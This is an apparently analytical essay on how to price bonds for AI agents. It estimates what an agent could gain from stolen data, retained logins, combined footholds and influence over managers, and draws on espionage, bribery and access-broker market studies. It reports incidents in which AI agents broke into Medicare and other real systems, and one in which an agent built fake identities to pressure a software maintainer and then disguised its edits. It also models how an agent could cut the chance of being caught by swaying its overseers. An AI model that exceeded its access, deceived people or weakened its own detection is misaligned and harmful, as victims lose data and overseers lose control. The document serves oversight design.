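Appraisals and court awards are mostly estimates of what stolen information might be worth. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) looked for its effects in an actual economy. East Germany ran informants in West Germany throughout the Cold War, and their reports included a great deal of industrial information. The study covers all of these reports from 1970 to 1989 and links them to the gap between West and East German total factor productivity in each industrial sector (described in an earlier version, Meyersson and Glitz, 2017). Total factor productivity is roughly how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

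Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the stolen information, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The size of the effect is uncertain. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, cites the 2017 version of their paper for an estimate that East German productivity would have been 10.3% lower in 1989. Comparisons like this are also difficult in general because a state may send its spies to industries in which it is already investing, which would make the spying look more productive than it was.

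According to ITIF, the programme cost about €11 million and brought in about €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. Even if the true return was a tenth of that, the cost of obtaining the information was no guide to its value. This matters for AI agents because copying a file costs them almost nothing.

The gains came mainly from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so an average value per document would be misleading. Suppose an agent has access to 1,000 files, of which 990 are worth nothing to its operator and ten are worth $50,000 each. The average is $500, which is the expected gain if the agent can copy only one file and must choose at random. But software can quickly read all 1,000 files and keep the ten valuable ones, for a gain of $500,000. A human informant with a camera and a few minutes alone in an office depended much more on luck.

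The effect was also especially large in sectors closer to the West German technological frontier. ITIF reports that espionage raised productivity in electronics by 41%. Perhaps an industry needs skilled engineers and suitable machines before it can do much with a stolen design. This explanation fits Howard's account, in which data is worth more to a holder who can act on it. It also suggests that a stolen file can become more valuable if its holder becomes more capable.

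The results don't transfer directly to a purchasing agent. East Germany could use stolen designs across whole industries for two decades, while a software vendor may have one factory or none. The study also measures the combined effect of a very large number of thefts, whereas a bond has to deter a particular one.

### The Medicare portal

In Australia in 2026, an AI agent took files that had no obvious price. During training in June, OpenAI asked an internal test model to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model lacked the safety measures of OpenAI's public products. When the model couldn't find the figures, it broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

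Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that the Medicare site's public reporting page would carry out instructions without a password, and used this to retrieve public and non-public data.

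The agent handled no payments, so a bond sized from a ledger would have been zero.

The government's systems didn't detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public about two weeks later. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic later acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. An operator that stands to lose a bond has a reason to keep quiet if it is the victim's only source of proof. The government now plans to make reporting compulsory.

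Nobody appears to have published a value for the files. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the incident's direct implications "minor" in November. However, the government has not released the full review. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on investigating breaches by its agents. This is the only large sum in the coverage, and it is for OpenAI's incidents in general, including the Australian ones. It measures the operator's costs rather than the value of the stolen data, so it would be the same if the Medicare files had been worthless.

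ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public. It can no longer give any holder an advantage, because everyone else can read it. But it could have been worth something in June, depending on who held it. For the agent, it was a possible answer to a question about skin medicines. OpenAI had little obvious commercial use for that answer, since the question was a training exercise. A criminal might have ignored the spending figures but valued the site's program files and settings, which could have helped with a more damaging attack until the agency fixed the flaw.

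The same agents' activity at three other agencies varied just as much. According to Stanciuc, the data they downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already, so by Howard's measure it was worth only the effort of looking it up. They took survey totals from the Victorian health department, using a key that someone had left exposed. A model took system settings and logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales.

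It isn't clear what the agent took from Medicare. In a September 10 email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI described the material as parts of program files and settings and a list of files, and said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Stanciuc, writing after OpenAI's public apology later that month, reports that the agent took login credentials. Any valuation would have to resolve this conflict first, because a working login would be worth whatever its holder could later do with it.

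## Accumulated access

Access is a standing ability to act in someone else's system. It can be a login, a permission attached to an account, an account that the agent opened for itself, or a program that it left running. Access differs from the data that the agent sees through it. If the purchasing agent copies a supplier's price list, it has that day's prices, but if it keeps the login to the supplier's ordering system, it can also read next month's prices and perhaps place or cancel orders.

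An agent can copy a password as easily as other data, such as a price list. But a password has value only while a system accepts it, and the system's owner can revoke it at any time, which nobody can do to a copied file.

### The value of being able to wait

Suppose the purchasing agent finishes its job but keeps a login to one of the manufacturer's bank accounts, which holds $50,000. Emptying the account would cost the vendor $100,000, mostly in fees to the people who would move the money out of reach. The vendor would therefore lose $50,000 by using the login today. It can leave the login unused, so the immediate profit from having it is zero.

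Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the manufacturer wins a very large order and the balance grows to $3 million within a year. The vendor would then empty the account and clear $2.9 million, but would otherwise do nothing. The login is worth 0.1 × $2.9 million = $290,000 before discounting, or about $276,000 if the vendor discounts a year's wait at 5%. At the usual detection probability of 0.8, the undiscounted figure adds $362,500 to the required bond. The bond must also cover $250,000 for the cash that the agent could steal during the job, so it must exceed $612,500 in total.

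In finance, a right to do something later without any obligation to do it is an option, and the $290,000 is the login's option value. If B is the balance when the vendor decides and K is the cost of using the login, the option value is

E[max(B − K, 0)],

where E is again the average over everything that might happen. The zero stands for the choice to do nothing. If the vendor had to commit itself today to a theft in a year's time, it would expect only $245,000, because nine times out of ten it would spend $100,000 to steal $50,000. The other $45,000 comes from being able to check the balance first.

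Greater uncertainty about the balance makes the login more valuable. In each row below the average balance is $100,000, and so is the cost of using the login:

| Balance in a year's time | Value of the login |
|---|---|
| Certain to be $100,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 or $150,000, equally likely | $25,000 |
| $0 or $200,000, equally likely | $50,000 |
| 10% chance of $1 million, otherwise $0 | $90,000 |

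The vendor gains from every high balance and loses nothing from a low one, so a wider spread of possible balances can only help it. Someone who sized the bond from the average balance would value the login at zero in all four rows. Similarly, a login at a young company that might fail or grow fiftyfold can be worth more than one at a stable company with the same expected balance.

The login can't be worth more than the average balance the vendor expects to find in the account. But that average depends heavily on the small probability of a very large balance, which people usually have the least evidence about. In the $3 million example, each percentage point of that probability changes the required bond by $36,250.

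The manufacturer can avoid this estimate by limiting what the login can do. If the bank caps the login's total withdrawals at $100,000, the option is worth nothing, however large the balance becomes.

### Footholds that work together

In computer security, a foothold is a point inside a network from which an intruder can operate. Suppose the manufacturer's payment server accepts connections only from the office network and requires a password. The purchasing agent has a login to the office network, but that login alone gives it access to nothing worth stealing. The payment password alone is useless outside that network. With both, the agent could take $400,000.

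The two footholds are worth nothing when priced separately, but together they require a bond of more than $500,000 at a detection probability of 0.8. The network login has no single correct price, because it is worth nothing to most people and $400,000 to someone who already has the password. Ten footholds can form 1,023 different combinations, and an appraiser would need to know which of them give valuable access.

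The combination can also involve two clients. For example, the vendor's software might work for both the manufacturer and the accounting firm that looks after the payment password. Each client checks what the vendor could do with the access it granted, finds nothing of value, and asks for no extra bond. Each is right about its own systems but doesn't know what access the other has granted.

Duplicates have the opposite effect. A second login to the same office network adds nothing while the first one works, so adding up prices would overstate the total, but it can still be useful as a spare. If the password is sure to work and each login has an independent 50% chance of having stopped working by the time the agent wants it, the password and one login are worth $200,000. A second login raises that to $300,000.

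### Expiry and revocation

Many systems issue credentials that expire after a set time. This shortens the option, because the vendor can profit only if something worth taking appears before the deadline. Suppose the 10% chance of the large order is spread evenly over the year. A three-month login then has a 2.5% chance of reaching the $3 million, so it is worth $72,500. A one-week login is worth about $5,600 and adds about $7,000 to the bond, compared with $362,500 for a login that lasts the full year.

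Revocation means cancelling access before it would have expired. It removes the gain, while slashing only charges the vendor for it. If the manufacturer proves that the vendor kept the login and slashes its bond but doesn't change the password, the vendor still has an option worth $290,000. If the manufacturer also cancels the login before the balance has grown, the vendor loses its bond and gains nothing.

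The required bond is then much smaller, as it was for money that a bank can recover. If access is revoked whenever a breach is proven, the vendor keeps the option only 20% of the time. Its expected gain is $58,000, so a bond of more than $72,500 is enough.

Revoking access also takes less evidence than slashing a bond, because a principal has to prove misconduct to somebody before slashing but can usually change its own passwords on suspicion alone. If the manufacturer cancels the login in 95% of cases but proves the breach in only 80%, the expected gain falls to $14,500 and the bond only has to exceed $18,125. Cancelling every login at the end of the job, whether or not anyone suspects misconduct, would remove the gain altogether.

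Revoking an agent's access only works if the manufacturer knows about all of it. An agent that used its login to open a second account or install a program may still have access after the original login expires. Revoking access can also be disruptive. When an agent logs in under an employee's name, the manufacturer can't shut out the agent without shutting out the employee too.

### What criminals pay for access

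Access has a market price because some criminals, known as initial access brokers, specialise in breaking into firms and selling the way in. Many of their customers are ransomware operators, who lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them unless the victim pays.

Published averages for the price of access to a victim differ widely. The security firm Darkweb IQ found that the average fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average of about $671 for 2025. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) puts the average asking price at $113,275 for the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier.

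Most of that apparent rise probably comes from a change in the sample. Rapid7 surveyed five criminal forums, up from three the year before. The two additions were DarkForums, which had by far the highest prices, and RAMP, where the average was about $6,400. Among the original three, prices rose sixfold on Exploit and fell by half on BreachForums, and XSS had too few offers to analyse. An average is also a poor guide to a typical sale in this market. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reported that 39% of sales in Rapid7's earlier survey fell between $500 and $1,000.

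Access to a single person's accounts has sold for even less. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) reports median prices of $5 and $7 on two criminal markets.

These prices are small compared with what buyers can earn. The Record reports that Chainalysis, which traces blockchain payments, counted about $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025 and about $820 million in ransoms, or nearly $59 in ransoms for each dollar paid to brokers. The ratio isn't a rate of return, because brokers also buy from each other, some buyers have aims other than ransomware, and many ransomware groups get in without a broker, as Chainalysis warns in BeInCrypto's report. But Chainalysis also finds that payments to brokers tend to rise about 30 days before ransom payments do, so the two seem to be connected.

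The buyer's costs and failures explain part of the gap. Only 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, and the median payment was $59,565. At those rates, a buyer could expect about $16,700 from an average completed attack. If one purchase in ten (an invented figure) led to a completed attack, each purchase would bring in about $1,670 on average, before accounting for labour, software and the risk of arrest.

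Competition between sellers also keeps the price down. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in prices to an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. Brokers cite a victim's revenue to justify asking for more, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but a buyer who can buy access to a hundred similar firms won't pay what any one of them might yield.

Unlike a typical buyer of a login, the purchasing agent has used its login for months, so it knows what the login gives access to and doesn't need to find out whether a seller is lying. If the manufacturer valued the login at Darkweb IQ's $439, it would add about $549 to the bond instead of the required $362,500.

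The victim's loss can exceed any of these figures. The Record puts the economic damage from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at more than $2.5 billion, about three times the total collected that year by the ransomware groups in Chainalysis's count.

### Offers to insiders

An AI agent resembles an employee more than a burglar because its principal gave it access. The sums criminals offer employees for access are therefore a closer comparison than the prices they pay brokers.

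Criminals bribed customer support staff for customers' records in the breach that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025. Many of the staff worked in India for an outsourcing firm, TaskUs. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that such workers earned between $500 and $700 a month. A lawsuit described in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) alleges that the hackers paid $200 for each photo of customer data, and that one employee sometimes took 200 photos in a day. If the hackers paid for all of them, she could have earned $40,000 that day, more than four years' wages. TaskUs says the lawsuit has no merit and that it found only two employees who stole data.

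The hackers paid the staff for records they could see, and the staff kept their logins, so they could go back for more. The records weren't enough to break into Coinbase's vaults. According to someone who claimed to be one of the hackers, his group passed the records to other criminals who specialised in scams, and the groups agreed to split the proceeds. The scammers then posed as Coinbase employees and persuaded customers to hand over their cryptocurrency.

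Coinbase's notice to the State of Maine lists 69,461 people affected. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports $307 million in expenses from the theft in that quarter, or about $4,400 per affected person, roughly 22 times the alleged price of a photo. The expenses include legal costs as well as reimbursements to customers, and only the reimbursements reflect what the scammers took. The hackers also demanded $20 million to keep quiet, which Coinbase refused to pay.

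A bribe can be this far below the use value because it only has to satisfy the person who takes it. A support worker with no means of running the scam has little use for the records, so the bribe mainly has to compensate for the risk of getting caught. An AI agent with more skills might be able to run the scam without the specialists. The same access would then be worth more to the agent than to a human employee, even though outsiders would offer both the same bribe.

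TaskUs laid off 226 staff at the site in January 2025, which cut off their access, but nobody could get the photos back. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports the arrest of a former support worker in late December, about a year after the breach date Coinbase gave Maine.

In July 2025 a stranger offered the BBC's cyber correspondent Joe Tidy a share of a ransom in exchange for access to his work computer. Tidy writes in *'You'll never need to work again'* that the offer rose from 15% to 25%. The stranger, who claimed to represent a ransomware group called Medusa, estimated that the group could demand tens of millions. At 25%, Tidy's share of a $20 million ransom would be $5 million.

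A share of the proceeds avoids the problem Arrow identified, since the buyer doesn't have to know in advance what the access is worth. But the insider then has to trust a criminal to pay. The stranger proposed that the group put down a bond of half a bitcoin, then about $55,000, as a guaranteed minimum. If the ransom reached $20 million, though, the group could forfeit the bond and still save almost $5 million by cheating the insider.

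Tidy had only the stranger's word for any of this. He didn't have the high-level access that the group seems to have assumed, so his login might have been worth nothing to them. To find out, they asked him to run a command on his laptop and report what the laptop could reach. When he stalled, they tried to log in as him, and the BBC disconnected him from all its systems as a precaution. He had done nothing wrong, but the BBC didn't need to show wrongdoing before cutting him off.

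Tidy also mentions an IT worker in Brazil whom police arrested for selling his login to hackers. Police say the sale cost the banking victim $100 million.

### Three breaches without a profit

Access can build up even when nobody intends to sell it or steal anything with it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) discloses that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

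In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 obtained a security company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. An internal test model broke into the third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

It isn't clear that any of this was defection. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the models mostly believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 is the hardest case, because in all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of those runs, it did so after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. A bond would have done little to deter a model that thought it was following instructions.

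The disclosure mentions no money taken from the three organisations, but the credentials were worth something to anyone who could use them. They would let a holder do more, whatever its goals, and some researchers try to measure power in this goal-independent way. The credentials' value depended on what the organisations' systems contained, which Anthropic doesn't describe in detail, and on how long they kept working.

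Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and notified the organisations on July 27. The earliest incidents dated from April, so for about three months at least one victim had no particular reason to change its passwords.

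## Influence over the people and firms the agent works for

The purchasing agent recommends suppliers, and a manager decides which one gets each order. If the agent can change her decisions, the vendor can profit without stealing money, copying files or keeping a login. Influence here means a change in a principal's later decisions that the agent causes for its own ends, which in this example are the vendor's.

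Many of the reasons a manager follows an agent's advice are harmless. If the agent has found a cheap and reliable supplier 200 times in a row, she has good reason to trust it and check it less often. If it warns her that a supplier is close to bankruptcy and she switches to another, it has given her honest advice. Cases where the vendor also benefits are harder. Suppose the agent recommends the vendor's own small factory for an order, and the factory is the best choice. A reasonable test is whether the manager would make the same decision if she knew everything the agent knows, including who owns the factory. If she would, the recommendation is still honest advice, even though the vendor profits.

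### Adding up the changed decisions

For each decision that the agent affects, let q be the probability that the manager would decide in the vendor's favour without the agent's influence, and q′ the probability with it. Let v be what a favourable decision is worth to the vendor. The value of the influence is then

I = Σ (q′ − q) × v,

added up over all the affected decisions.

Suppose the manufacturer orders a part once a month, and each order would earn the vendor's factory $20,000. The manager would normally choose the factory 10% of the time, but the agent's slanted recommendations raise this to 35%. Over a year, the influence is worth 12 × 0.25 × $20,000 = $60,000. She also decides whether to renew the vendor's contract, which is worth $400,000 to the vendor, and the agent raises the chance of renewal from 50% to 60%. That adds $40,000, for a total of $100,000. If the chance of detection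 is 80%, the bond would have to be $125,000 larger.

Almost none of the figures in this calculation can be found in the manufacturer's records, because they show what the manager decided but not what she would have decided without the agent's influence. If the factory wins four orders out of twelve, it may have won only one of them on merit, or all four. The effect on the renewal is even harder to estimate, because the renewal happens only once, and a single outcome cannot show that its probability was 60% rather than 50%.

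The manufacturer could run an experiment in which the manager sees the agent's recommendation for some orders, chosen at random, and decides the rest without it. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 35%, it would need roughly 40 orders of each kind, or nearly seven years of monthly orders. Even then, habits the manager had learned from the agent might affect the orders she decided alone.

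The list of affected decisions is also open-ended. A manager who relies on the agent may give it wider permissions, recommend it to another department or drop a competing service. The value of each decision depends on the vendor's other business, which the manufacturer can't see.

### Influence over detection

The manager is also one of the people who might catch the agent. If the accountants notice an odd payment, they will probably ask her about it first, and if she vouches for the agent, they may not investigate further.

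In the original example, deterring a $200,000 theft required a bond of more than $250,000, because the detection probability was 0.8. If the manager's misplaced confidence lowers that probability to 0.4, the required bond doubles to $500,000, even though the agent can't steal any more than before. If the agent also gains the $100,000 from changed decisions, the bond must exceed $300,000 / 0.4 = $750,000, which is three times the original bond for a gain only half again as large.

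The manager's silence makes slashing less likely, so its effect has to go into the detection probability, p. Adding its value to the vendor's gain instead produces a bond that is too small. With a bond of $260,000, lowering the chance of slashing from 0.8 to 0.4 saves the vendor $104,000 on average. Adding this to the $200,000 gain and dividing by the old probability of 0.8 gives a bond of $380,000. At the new probability of 0.4, the expected loss from that bond is only $152,000, which is less than the $200,000 gain. The calculation fails because a larger bond also makes the manager's silence more valuable to the vendor.

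Earned trust can also lower p. A manager who stops checking because the agent has always been right gives it the same opening as a manager it has manipulated, whether or not the agent behaved well for that purpose. Checks by people who never deal with the agent are more robust. In the example, the accountants could ask the supplier, rather than the manager, about an odd payment.

### Recorded bribes in Peru

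Records occasionally show what someone paid for influence over officials. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels. He demanded receipts, made some recipients sign contracts and filmed his meetings with them. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

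| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels |

The judges' total is partly a guess because the records are incomplete. Montesinos also gave favours, such as help with lawsuits, so the cash was only part of what he gave.

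McMillan and Zoido explain the gap mainly by bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and another five to stay in their parties and inform for him. He could choose from 69 opposition members, so none could demand much. In the model they apply, he paid politicians and judges a little more than the value they placed on their reputations. Television was different because any one popular channel could expose him. He had to bribe them all, and each owner could demand a share of what the whole arrangement was worth.

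A bribe paid to a judge is therefore close to a seller's price and reveals little about what the buyer gained. A bribe paid to a channel reflects more of the buyer's gain, but still only part of it. Either kind of payment shows only that Montesinos thought what he was buying was worth at least what he paid.

The price of controlling one channel also changed with its owner. Baruch Ivcher, Channel 2's majority owner, later said he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over its news. The government then stripped him of his citizenship, which barred him from owning a channel, and a judge handed control to minority shareholders. They sold Montesinos control of the news for $500,000 a month. At that rate, $19 million would have paid for more than three years.

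Montesinos paid nothing to Channel N, a cable channel with tens of thousands of viewers. The channel may have seemed too small to matter, or its owners may have refused his money. In September 2000 it repeatedly broadcast a film of him bribing a congressman, other channels followed, and the government fell. Keeping the channel silent would have been worth far more to him than the size of its audience suggested.

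Some of the bribes lowered the chance of detection. Ernesto Gamarra sat on a congressional committee investigating where Montesinos got his money, and Montesinos paid him to steer the investigation elsewhere. Control of television also protected the other deals, since honest judges had nowhere to report corrupt colleagues.

McMillan and Zoido argue that the judges were worth nothing to Montesinos without television, but made television more valuable to him once he had it. Influence over several people can therefore be worth more than the sum the formula gives, as can two footholds held together.

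An AI agent that influences a manager through its advice doesn't have to bribe her. She doesn't know that she is doing a vendor a favor, so she doesn't ask for payment or weigh the risk to her reputation. The bribe she would accept might indicate how honest she is, but it doesn't measure what her decisions are worth to the vendor.

### Share prices and political connections

Investors sometimes put a value on a firm's influence without knowing how the firm uses it. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, studied Indonesia under President Suharto, where many large firms depended on government favours. A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from one to five by how much their profits depended on political connections. Fisman applied the ratings to 79 listed companies and looked at their share prices during six episodes between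 1995 and 1997 when Suharto was rumoured to be ill.

In all six episodes, the shares of more dependent companies did worse on average. The difference ranged from about 0.2 to nearly 1 percentage point for each step on the scale, and it was larger when the rumours alarmed investors more. When Fisman pooled the episodes, each step was associated with an extra fall of about 0.28 percentage points for every 1% the Indonesian market lost, after removing the effect of movements elsewhere in Asia.

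The rumours only made Suharto's departure more likely, so these falls were much smaller than the full value of the connections. To estimate that value, Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would have dropped if Suharto had died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20%. His regression implies that in that case the most dependent companies would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent ones. Fisman warns that this estimate goes far beyond the range of his data. It could also be too low, because some connections might have kept their value under the next president.

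The 23 points are investors' estimate of what shareholders stood to lose. This is closer to the buyer's gain than a bribe is, but it leaves out what the firms spent on keeping their connections, because that spending had already reduced their profits. The investors seem to have been right to expect a loss. *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, a later World Bank working paper, found that firms connected to Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned.

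Share prices can also miss a gain if insiders trade on it first. In the Teapot Dome affair of the early 1920s, oil magnates bribed an American cabinet member to lease them the navy's oil reserves. Fohlin and Teodorescu (2019), in *The Value of Cronyism*, estimate that the top shareholders of one company, Sinclair Consolidated, made excess returns of around $242 million. Most of the news was in the share price before the public learned of the leases, so the rise on announcement day would have been a poor measure of the gain.

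This method needs a listed company and a sudden change in its influence, and a private software vendor has no share price.

### What buyers pay for control

A controlling shareholder has power over nearly every decision a company makes and can use it to gain private benefits, which the other shareholders don't share. Investors buy and sell this control openly. Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, estimated the private benefits from 412 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries.

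Their method compares the price per share that the buyer paid for the block with the market price just after the announcement. In 1999 the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation at 508 shekels a share, when the market price was 363. The premium was 40% on 53% of the shares, or about 21% of the value of the company's total equity. The average across the 39 countries was 14%, and country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The published version, Dyck and Zingales (2004), reported the same average and range from 393 sales. Control can have a negative value because it brings burdens, such as legal liability and damage to the owner's reputation if the company fails.

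The buyer and seller negotiate a premium between what control is worth to each of them. Dyck and Zingales estimate that sellers capture about two thirds of the gains from a sale. If control is worth $10 million to the seller and $40 million to the buyer, and nothing else about the company changes, the premium would be about $30 million. It would reach the full $40 million only if competition between buyers pushed it that high.

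These premiums are not a reliable upper limit on what a purchasing agent's influence over a manufacturer could be worth, even though the agent has less power than an owner. At 14%, the limit for a manufacturer worth $20 million would be $2.8 million, but 14% is an average, and the worst case could be higher. Also, the holder of a 53% stake bears 53% of any fall in the company's value, while an outside vendor bears none of it, so the vendor might do damage that no controlling shareholder would find worthwhile.

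Dyck and Zingales also explain why private benefits are hard to measure directly. If outside shareholders could prove in court that the controlling shareholder was taking something, they could stop it, so the benefits that survive tend to be the ones nobody can prove. One of their examples is a company that trades a large volume of goods with its owner's other businesses at slightly distorted prices.

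A purchasing agent could do the same. Suppose it steers $5 million of orders to the vendor's factory at prices 2% above the best alternative. The vendor gains $100,000, but people can honestly disagree about a part's quality and the right price for it. If the chance of proving a breach is only 0.05, deterring this gain requires a bond of more than $2 million, eight times what was needed to deter the theft of $200,000 in cash.

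### Persuasion measured in donations

For AI systems, the best evidence on influence comes from experiments that observe both q and q′. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 people. The last one measured persuasion in real money. Each participant had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

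Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. A typical conversation lasted ten minutes. Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the neutral group shows roughly what the others would have given anyway. The manufacturer can't observe what its manager would otherwise have done.

A donation is a better measure of influence than a stated opinion because it costs the giver money. Its value to the recipient is also known, so the 21.3 pence supplies everything the influence formula needs for one decision. But that decision was a small one about a windfall, made straight after talking to a stranger about a good cause. A manager approving a $500,000 contract has more reason and more time to check the facts. She has also worked with the agent for months, which might make her easier or harder to persuade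 than a stranger.

A single donation can't show how long influence lasts, so the researchers gave the participants another £1 bonus in September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversation. They found no detectable effect from either the AI or the canvassers. In the three earlier experiments, the AI had shifted opinions on British policy by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points of this remained after a median of ten months.

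The size of a bond depends a good deal on how fast influence fades. In the earlier example, influence over twelve monthly orders was worth $60,000 a year, assuming it never weakened. If it instead came from a single conversation just before the first order, and faded steadily at the same rate as those opinions, it would be worth about $25,000. This is only an illustration, because purchasing decisions may not behave like opinions on policy. An agent could also speak to the manager every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or build on it.

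The opinion experiments also suggest a way to reduce the effect. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by about 4 points, from roughly 14, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A manufacturer could limit how much its agent writes to the manager, though most of the effect would remain.

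People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up. This affects how likely a defecting agent is to be caught as well as how much it gains, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI system could sway the people whose job is to audit it.

### A software maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to influence a real gatekeeper who wasn't its principal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models on a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' cyber safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities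 to press one of them to approve the code.

The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

AISI found no real-world harm and isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't complete the exercise without going beyond its intended scope, but it also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

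One refusal is weak evidence about how often such pressure would work. If each maintainer had only a 3% chance of giving in, an agent that approached 100 of them independently would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The value of an approval would also vary widely by project, because malicious code in a widely used program can give access to every system that runs it.

The fake identities are a particular problem for rules that require several people to agree. A manufacturer might ask for two outside references before accepting a new supplier. An agent that could invent both would satisfy the rule without influencing anyone else. Requiring approval from two known employees would be safer, if the second doesn't simply follow the first.

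AISI discovered the incident when its own security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert didn't depend on the judgment of anyone the agent had tried to persuade.

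## Positioning for later, larger moves

An agent can defect in order to be better placed for a second, more profitable defection. The gain from the first one then has two parts:

G = g + δ(D − H).

Here g is the immediate payoff, such as stolen cash. D is the value of the agent's future if it defects now, and H is its value if the agent stays honest. The vendor profits from the agent's conduct in the running example, so D and H are values to the vendor. Neither includes the bond, which already enters the deterrence condition as pS. The discount factor δ is today's value of a dollar that arrives later, which at 5% a year is about 95 cents for a dollar due in a year.

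A ledger records only g, so it leaves out D − H. This difference is often negative. For example, a vendor known for stealing loses customers, and the prospect of that loss helps deter theft. The difference is positive when defecting opens up something that honest work would not.

### A first move that earns nothing

Suppose the manufacturer belongs to a purchasing group of 300 firms that is about to choose one vendor to handle payments for all its members. The winner could steal $50 million before anyone noticed. The agent's vendor has a 1% chance of winning. The group asks the manufacturer to report on the software it has tried. The agent compiles the figures and makes a rival product look unreliable, which raises its own vendor's chance to 5%.

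No money has moved, so g is zero and a ledger-based bound would require no bond. Leaving aside the fees from honest work, H is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, and D is 5%, or $2.5 million, so the false report is worth $2 million before discounting. If the truth comes out only after the group has made its choice, the vendor keeps its advantage even if the manufacturer proves the breach. At a detection probability of 0.8, the bond must then exceed $2.5 million.

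The required bond depends on the size of the prize and on how long and how steeply the vendor discounts it:

| Later prize | No discounting | Five years at 5% | Five years at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $250,000 | $196,000 | $100,000 |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $1.96 million | $1.0 million |
| $500 million | $25 million | $19.6 million | $10.0 million |

An error in the prize distorts the bond more than an error in the discount rate does. Quadrupling the rate roughly halves the bond, but a prize ten times larger needs a bond ten times larger, and the prize is harder to guess. The bond also depends heavily on the change in probability. For a $50 million prize, each percentage point changes the undiscounted bond by $625,000, and the change in probability is as hard to observe as the agent's effect on its own contract renewal.

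The relevant discount rate is the vendor's own. A patient vendor is easier to deter from a crude theft that would drive away future customers, but it also puts more value on a false report that might benefit it in five years.

### Honest until the stakes rise

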